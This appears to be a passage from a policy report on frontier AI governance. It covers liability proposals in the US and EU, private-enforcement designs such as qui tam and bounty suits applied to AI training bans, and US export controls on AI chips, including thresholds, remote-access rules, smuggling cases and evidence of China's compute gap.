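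Pooling would also be harder with so few companies. If five developers shared a $16 billion pool equally, each would owe $3.2 billion, which the richest could afford, but a $1 trillion pool would require $200 billion from each. A smaller pool could still be useful because each company would have money at stake in its rivals' safety. A proposal in Lawfare for "shared residual liability" builds on this idea by making frontier firms cover damages that another frontier firm could not pay.

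### American bills and shields

The main federal bill on AI liability, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the dispute over whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Plaintiffs could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or a dangerously defective product, and courts could sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself, according to PolicyRisk. State attorneys general and the US attorney general could also sue.

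Third-party misuse would remain a problem under the bill, because plaintiffs would still have to prove that the system was a sufficiently close cause of their injury. The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns could be unfair to companies. Covering past harm would not make companies more careful, because they can't change what they have already done. Two more senators signed on in March 2026, but WTF Vote's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as waiting in committee in June.

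The July hacking incident led to more proposals. On 30 September several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported. Three leading senators were also drafting a bill that would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If it also displaced ordinary tort claims, victims could have fewer rights than they do now. Weil recommends that any such law include a savings clause stating that it leaves tort law intact. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

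By contrast, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify for this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI backed the bill in April and Anthropic opposed it.

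OpenAI argued that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Weil told Munis that the bill was "pretty indefensible" because it required so little in return for near-total protection. Oddly, the bill would have allowed a negligence suit against a developer whose carelessness killed 99 people but not against one whose carelessness killed 100.

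OpenAI withdrew its support on 12 May and endorsed mandatory outside audits instead, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Audits could help future plaintiffs, because a developer that ignored an auditor's warning would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

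### Europe's new product law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence suits over AI easier. Courts could have ordered developers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI.

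The EU has passed a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, provided the plaintiff shows it is likely. The directive also ends countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items.

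A European family in the Raines' position would therefore avoid the American argument over whether a chatbot is a product. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm. In most countries, a developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a powerful defence for developers of frontier models, who often can't explain why their models behave as they do.

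The directive would have been no use to Hugging Face after the July break-in, because only individuals can claim under it, not companies.

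## What if people who were not harmed could sue to enforce a ban?

A damages suit needs a victim, so it can't stop a dangerous training run that has not hurt anyone yet. A legislature can instead let people sue over a breach of the ban, whether or not it harmed them. American legislatures have tried four main designs.

| Design | Who may sue | What the plaintiff can win | Can officials stop the suit? |
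|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental citizen suit | Anyone whose interests the violation affects | A court order and legal fees; penalties go to the government | Yes, by enforcing the law themselves first |
| Whistleblower suit under the False Claims Act | Anyone with evidence of fraud on the government, usually an insider | 15–30% of the money recovered | Yes, even after declining to join it |
| Fixed damages under Illinois's biometric privacy law | The person whose data a company mishandled | $1,000 or $5,000, or the actual loss if greater | No |
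| Bounty suit under Texas's SB 8 | Almost anyone except a public official | At least $10,000, legal fees and a court order | No |

Congress introduced **citizen suits** in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and included them in most later environmental laws. Under the Clean Water Act, the plaintiff must give the polluter and the regulators 60 days' notice, so that the polluter can comply or officials can bring their own case. The penalties can be large. Environmental groups that sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over emissions from a Texas refinery and chemical complex won $14.25 million for the US Treasury, but appeals judges were still considering the case in 2024. These laws already apply to AI companies as polluters. In June 2025, lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, notified xAI that the group intended to sue over the gas turbines at its Memphis data centre. Such a suit can enforce limits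 on the turbines' exhaust, but not on the AI model they power.

**Whistleblower suits.** Under the False Claims Act, people who knowingly cheat the federal government out of money must pay three times the loss plus penalties. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year, and settlements and judgments in these and earlier suits exceeded $5.3 billion. Not all of that money has been paid, because the year's figures include judgments still on appeal, such as $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, according to *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* by TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers.

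A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one (*740 ILCS 14/20*). In 2019 the state's supreme court held that plaintiffs did not have to show any harm beyond the violation. Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, counted 12 federal cases in 2018 and 173 in 2020. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit that Illinois users had brought in 2015.

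**Bounty suits.** Texas's Senate Bill 8 (SB 8), which took effect in September 2021, banned abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. It barred officials from enforcing the ban and instead let private people sue anyone who performed an abortion or helped someone get one. Almost all Texas clinics immediately stopped offering abortions after six weeks, according to the Texas Tribune's *Texas state court throws out lawsuit against doctor who violated abortion law* (2022). *Mental Distress Among Females Following 2021 Abortion Restrictions in Texas* cites a 57% fall in abortions at Texas facilities, although more Texans travelled to other states for abortions. People filed only a handful of suits, so nearly all of the law's effect came from the threat of being sued.

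A $10,000 bounty would not deter a frontier developer the way it deterred abortion clinics. Clinics risked having to pay that sum for every abortion, and they could not recover their legal costs even if they won. A lab might carry out only one forbidden training run a year, so the penalty would have to be closer to the billions of dollars in the earlier example to deter it.

### Who can sue without an injury?

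Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, but in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Supreme Court rejected a suit by conservationists who hoped to see threatened animals abroad "some day". Because they had no definite plans to go, they had no imminent injury. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the court allowed a suit by people who had stopped using a river near their homes because they feared pollution. Citizen suits are therefore still possible, but mostly for people with a personal connection to the damage.

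The court applied the same reasoning to damages in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked more than 8,000 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* explains that only 1,853 of them had standing, because the bureau had sent only their reports to other businesses. If people could sue without showing concrete harm, the court reasoned in a passage that JD Supra quotes, Congress could let "virtually any citizen" sue over virtually any breach of federal law.

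Congress therefore probably couldn't let people who were not harmed collect a bounty in federal court from a lab that broke an AI ban. A plaintiff could argue that a training run puts their life at risk. *TransUnion* suggests that a risk of future harm can support a court order to stop, but only if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial. The plaintiff would have to prove how dangerous the run is, which a ban on training is meant to make unnecessary.

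Whistleblower suits avoid this difficulty because the injured party is the government. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the False Claims Act assigns the whistleblower part of the government's claim. That claim is usually for lost money, and a forbidden training run costs the government nothing. But the Supreme Court also described breaking a federal law as an injury to the government's sovereignty, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that this kind of injury was enough to support a suit over false patent markings. On the same theory, Congress could probably offer whistleblowers who sue over forbidden training runs a share of a fixed penalty.

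The government's power to delegate these suits is in dispute. In 2024 a Florida judge, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, held that whistleblowers act as federal officers, so the Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint them. The Eleventh Circuit reversed her decision on 1 September 2026, because a whistleblower's role ends with the case. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that the court left two other arguments for the trial judge to decide. Both concern whether Congress can give a private person the president's power to enforce the law. Every federal appeals court that has ruled on these suits has upheld them, but three Supreme Court justices have said the objections deserve a hearing. Janssen is raising the objections in its appeal, which has gone to mediation. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts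 About False Claims* (2026) expects the question to reach the Supreme Court.

State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, which is one reason states can offer broader rights to sue. Companies often move biometric cases to federal court, where judges have dismissed them for lack of standing, as Fensom and colleagues explain. State courts can also set their own limits on who may sue. Alan Braid, a San Antonio doctor, openly broke SB 8 to attract a test case, and three people sued him. In December 2022, after Braid had closed his clinic, a Texas judge dismissed the first suit to be resolved because the abortion had not directly affected the plaintiff.

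Clinics had tried to challenge SB 8 earlier, in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021). People usually challenge a law as unconstitutional by suing the official who enforces it, but SB 8 had no such official. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that the clinics could sue four licensing officials, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report* (2021). A narrower majority held that they could not sue court clerks or the state's attorney general. The Texas Supreme Court then ruled that the licensing officials had no power to enforce SB 8 either, which ended the challenge.

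The Supreme Court decided only whom the clinics could sue in advance. It did not decide whether SB 8 was constitutional, or approve private enforcement of bans in general. Anyone sued under such a law can still argue in their defence that it is unconstitutional, but they have to break it first. A frontier developer could afford to do that more easily than a clinic or a university laboratory.

### Would private enforcers help an AI ban?

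The main argument for recruiting private enforcers is that a lab's staff know about a forbidden project long before any official does. If each person on a project independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% with five people and 64% with 50. A reward should raise each person's chance of reporting, and it would matter most for large projects, which are also the most likely to reach the frontier.

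*Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this idea furthest. It adapts a proposal by Robin Hanson in which lawbreakers pay fines directly to whoever turns them in. People would insure against these fines, and insurers would charge more to customers who looked suspicious, such as those who bought many AI chips. Insurers would have their own reason to watch for secret projects. The post calls the idea a "hare-brained scheme". A related website, *Extinction Bounties*, lists collusion, false tips and chilling effects among the drawbacks.

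Private suits could also continue when prosecutors are unwilling to act, perhaps because the government wants the technology or is close to the company that makes it. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* reports $2.29 billion in settlements and judgments from cases the government had declined to join, though the Janssen verdict probably accounts for most of that.

But the False Claims Act protects only against officials who do nothing, not against officials who want the case to end. Brook Jackson, who worked for a company running trials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, sued over what she said was false data. The government declined to join and later asked the court to dismiss the suit, partly because it conflicted with public-health policy. In November 2026 an appeals court agreed (Willett 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*). An administration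 that considered an AI project vital to national defence could end a whistleblower's suit in the same way. Congress could remove the government's power to dismiss, but that would strengthen the constitutional objection that private people are exercising the president's authority.

Critics of private enforcement worry about suits that serve no public purpose. A patent law once let anyone sue a company that falsely marked its products as patented. The penalty was up to $500 per article, and the person who sued kept half. After a court ruled in 2009 that the penalty applied to each article, people filed hundreds of suits. One patent lawyer sued a maker of disposable cups over more than 21 billion lids stamped with expired patents. At the maximum rate, the government's half would have been about $5.4 trillion. The lawyer lost, and in 2011 Congress restricted such suits to the government and to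 competitors harmed by the false marking.

Illinois had a similar problem with biometric data. A man who said he had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times to enter a railway company's sites could have claimed $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. A prosecutor could have ignored such a breach or given a warning, but a plaintiff who stands to gain millions has no reason to. In 2024, Illinois limited each person to one recovery. Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend #4* counts 150 new biometric suits in 2025, down from 427 the year before. An AI law with a penalty for each query or each copy of a model would create the same risk, because one missing form could count as millions of violations.

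Plaintiffs may also settle for money and let the forbidden activity continue. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave a 23% stake in Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to people whose photographs it had collected, so those people now gain if its business grows. A lawyer who sued over a banned AI model might accept a payment that left the model running. To prevent this, a statute could require a judge to order the model's deletion before approving any settlement.

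SB 8 shows how a legislature can use private suits to keep a doubtful law in force while nobody can get a court to strike it down. California copied the method in 2022, letting private people sue sellers of certain illegal guns for at least $10,000. Texas went further with House Bill 7, in force since December 2025, which lets them sue suppliers of abortion pills for at least $100,000, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Protecting Doctors from Texas's Bounty Hunter Law*. Plaintiffs unconnected to the pregnancy can keep only a tenth of that, and the rest goes to charity.

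States can also retaliate. When a Texas man sued a California doctor under House Bill 7, the plaintiff's lawyers complained in *Plaintiffs Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that California law would let the doctor sue back, and also sue witnesses who helped the plaintiff. If one state let its residents sue over AI training in another, the state that hosted the labs could protect them with a law like California's.

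### What AI laws have chosen

Legislators have mostly left enforcement of AI safety laws to public officials. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets a member of the public sue over a missing report, although SB 53 lets employees sue if their employer punishes them for raising certain safety concerns.

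Even Texas did not use the SB 8 model for AI. Its 2025 AI law bans developing systems with the intent to incite suicide or crime, but only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the developer 60 days to fix the violation.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, does allow private suits. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine, where a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A person who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can claim the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The fixed sum helps people whose loss is hard to measure, but someone who merely noticed that an operator had no protocol could not sue. The difference from SB 53 makes sense because a chatbot's users can often see a violation, while only insiders and auditors can tell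 whether a lab has followed its safety framework. That is a reason to give insiders a larger role than SB 53 does.

### A whistleblower suit over a banned training run

Suppose Congress banned unlicensed training runs above a certain size, set a penalty of $1 billion and copied the procedure of the False Claims Act. An engineer sees from a data centre's logs that a run will pass the limit next week. Her lawyer files a complaint in federal court under seal, so only the judge and the government can see it, and the lab doesn't yet know about the suit. The government has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join, and can ask for more time.

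This secrecy suits fraud cases, because investigators can collect evidence before the company destroys it. It works less well for stopping a training run that may finish within weeks, because the engineer couldn't ask for an order against the lab without revealing the suit. An AI statute would need a faster route, such as requiring officials to review the complaint within days and letting a judge halt the run in the meantime. A citizen suit with 60 days' notice would be even worse, because the notice would warn the lab and the run could end before the suit was filed. Under the Clean Water Act, citizens can't sue over violations that are wholly in the past. Banning possession of the finished model would avoid that limit, since the violation would continue for as long as the lab kept the weights.

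If the government joined, it would take charge of the case. It would have to show that the lab more likely than not knew it was exceeding the limit, and it could use the logs, electricity bills and chip orders as evidence. Under the current shares, the engineer would receive between $150 million and $250 million from a $1 billion penalty. If the government declined and she won alone, she would receive between $250 million and $300 million. A penalty that grew each day would give her a reason to wait before reporting. The False Claims Act reduces this incentive by letting only the first whistleblower sue over a given fraud, so anyone who waits may lose the reward to a colleague.

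The lab might fire her before the case was over. The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, but Jackson's claim failed even though her employer fired her on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. The trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged that she engaged in conduct the Act protects, or that her employer knew about it. An engineer who told her manager that a run was unsafe, without calling it illegal, could have the same difficulty unless the AI statute protected safety complaints that don't allege a violation.

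The engineer may also have helped to set up the training run. Under the False Claims Act, a judge can reduce the share of a whistleblower who planned the violation, and a whistleblower convicted of a crime for taking part gets nothing. If the training run were also a crime, the people with the best evidence would risk prison by coming forward. The reward would do little to encourage them unless prosecutors could promise them immunity, which the British draft tries to make possible.

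## Have export controls on AI chips slowed anyone down?

Prosecutors and whistleblowers can act only once they know about a forbidden project. Export controls can work earlier, by keeping a developer from getting the chips needed for a large training run. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives several years of results to examine.

The chip controls have a narrower purpose than the criminal bans. When it revised them, BIS (2023) said they were meant to restrict China's access to technology that would modernise its armed forces.

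### How the rules cover a chip

Whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS's Commerce Control List has one entry for advanced AI chips and another for computers that contain them. An exporter can send these items to Canada without a licence but needs one for China. Since 2023 the exporter has also needed one to supply a company whose headquarters or parent is in China, even if the chips are going to the company's office in Malaysia.

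BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, universities and other bodies that it considers a risk. Exporters usually need a licence to send them American goods, including goods that are not on the control list. BIS added Chinese chip designers to the Entity List in October 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Export controls on AI chips would be easy to avoid if they didn't cover goods made abroad. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has most of its chips made in Taiwan by TSMC, and they could be shipped from there to Shanghai without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to some foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory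 uses American tools, so the rule can cover chips made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

The foreign direct product rule gives BIS jurisdiction over factories in Taiwan, but it doesn't place inspectors in them. In 2024, researchers took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a processor made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, even though Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019.

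A licence requirement can still allow sales, depending on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses an application unless there is an unusual reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each sale. BIS can switch between these policies without changing the list of controlled chips, as it did in January 2026.

### Where the threshold lies

The rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its H20 about 148 trillion:

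H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400

Multiplying by bit length makes TPP comparable across number formats. The H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same for both.

The 2023 revision sets the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a second test, based on TPP divided by the chip's area, so that a maker could not avoid the control by selling several small, dense chips instead of a large one.

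| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Licence policy for China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | About 2,400 | Below the threshold, but Nvidia has needed a licence since April 2025 |
| A100 | 312 | About 5,000 | Case by case |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | About 15,800 | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia has twice designed chips to stay under the limits. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. These sales were legal until the revised rule took effect in November 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. Nvidia then brought out the H20, whose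 performance score of 2,368 is just below 2,400, where a lighter set of restrictions began.

TPP also leaves out memory. The H20's memory can deliver about 4 terabytes of data per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate answers. The H20 is therefore good for running models, though weak for training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export the chip, but that summer it said it would grant licences.

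### Four years of changing rules

After 2023 the Biden administration worried about chips reaching China through other countries. In January 2025 BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to almost the whole world and to the weights of some models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes its three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting small orders, and individual companies could qualify for more by meeting strict security conditions.

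CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted that the cap would allow fewer chips as they became more powerful, because it was set in total processing performance (TPP). The same allowance would cover only about 22,000 of the newer B200s. CSIS also warned that countries such as India and Malaysia might resent depending on US goodwill, and that some might build their own AI industries or turn to China.

In May 2025 the Trump administration said officials would leave the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. No general replacement followed for well over a year, and exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Blackwell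 chips during this period without the required licences. Nobody has published a reliable count. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that such sales had always needed a licence and still did.

Meanwhile, the administration relaxed the limits on direct sales to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 there, and the rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie 2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) gives the new limit as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, more than four times the old threshold.

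The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and requires the buyer to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. For each product, such as Nvidia's H200, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that go to American customers.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in a data centre in another country. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power in this way was not an export, and confirmed that in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing could therefore rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia, even though it could not legally receive any itself.

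CSIS cited a projection that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That is more than three times the power available to the computers at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres.

On 19 November 2026 a new BIS rule restricted the practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million:

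12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or about 330 B200s. A data centre in Thailand could rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers without reaching the limit, but not 1,000. Sites that pool their resources over a network count as one. Operators that already exceeded the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

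BIS regulates the physical chips, based on what the exporter or a later holder knows about their use, rather than treating rental itself as an export. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't safely ignore obvious warning signs. But a supplier deceived by its customer may have broken no rule. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge, which could lead to lawsuits.

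Congress could settle the question of authority by statute. The House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, according to Introl. The AI OVERWATCH Act (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the Senate in April, would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the bill's sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, had got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, then agreed to attach three chip bills to the final version.

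House Republicans released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, require businesses to track their chips, and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said it would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. A statute would be harder to reverse than the rules BIS has issued and withdrawn since 2022. The House had not yet voted when the text came out, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

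### Who enforces the controls?

BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million in 2024 to oversee everything the EAR cover, including machine tools, aircraft parts and chemicals. At one point a single BIS officer covered Southeast Asia, where much of the suspected diversion took place.

Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would provide more computing power than Horinger. If the true number was closer to 10,000, smuggling would hardly matter to China's largest developers.

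Federal prosecutors brought several large cases in 2025 and 2026:

- In August 2025, they charged two Chinese nationals in California with sending chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025).
- In November 2025 a Florida indictment accused a group of exporting Nvidia chips to China, Fortune (2025) reported. The government is also seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s after agents stopped a shipment, according to Fortune (2026).
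- In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, two other businessmen were in custody, and agents had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.
- In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

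The Supermicro case alone involves an amount about 13 times BIS's 2024 budget. It also led senators to urge the Commerce Department, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), to pause or reconsider all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

A person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, and BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. By Becker's condition, the maximum fine would deter a dealer who makes a 50% profit on a shipment only if the chance of paying it were above 25%. With so few investigators, the chance may well be lower. Prison is a stronger threat, but less so for people in countries that won't extradite them.

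Officials announced the Gatekeeper case on the same day that Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China (The Wire China, 2026). That timing weakened the case as a deterrent. Courts can still punish someone for exporting without a licence after the government becomes willing to grant one. But deterrence depends partly on people believing the conduct is wrong, and the government had just called similar sales acceptable.

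The case that has drawn the most attention involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department that Megaspeed had received billions of dollars' worth of American chips. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over a criminal inquiry. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through its territory. No charge had been announced in the case by mid-November.

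Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told Congress that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that after 11 hours of questioning he accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up there. He defends Nvidia by saying it did not know. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it and when.

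Officials' priorities may have slowed the case too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. A licensing agency can hold back for diplomatic reasons like this one, and no court will review them. In announcing the November rule, BIS (2026) described it as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Elizabeth Warren asked at the 3 December hearing why the government had let Nvidia put security at risk.

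### Signs that the controls have held China back

The clearest evidence is about hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates partly from satellite images that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

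Electricity does not explain the difference. Horinger has about 18% as much power for its computers as Colossus 2 had in September but only 7% of the computing capacity, because Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work.

In Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centres over time, the record was about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, so Horinger was a little over two years behind. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The record had passed that level by February 2025, so the site would then be about three years behind. These figures describe single sites, however, and Chinese companies also use smaller data centres at home and rented ones abroad.

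China's total computing power is much less certain, because estimates have to combine legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad, all of which are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't tell how China is using or abusing computing power without better information about who the customers are.

Production figures support the same conclusion as Horinger. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying these means Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028 and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would leave it about 100 times ahead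 overall. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines probably explain much of the gap, since Huawei is stuck with older manufacturing processes.

Chinese executives complain about a lack of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that industry leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States, and pointed to the same shortage. Companies that want cheaper chips or state support have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but doing so also makes them look weaker to investors.

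The November rule could provide a more direct test. Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast comes from people close to a company that would like the rule to fail, and Moonshot might find other chips. It also implies that the earlier controls had left Moonshot with enough computing power for a major release about every six months.

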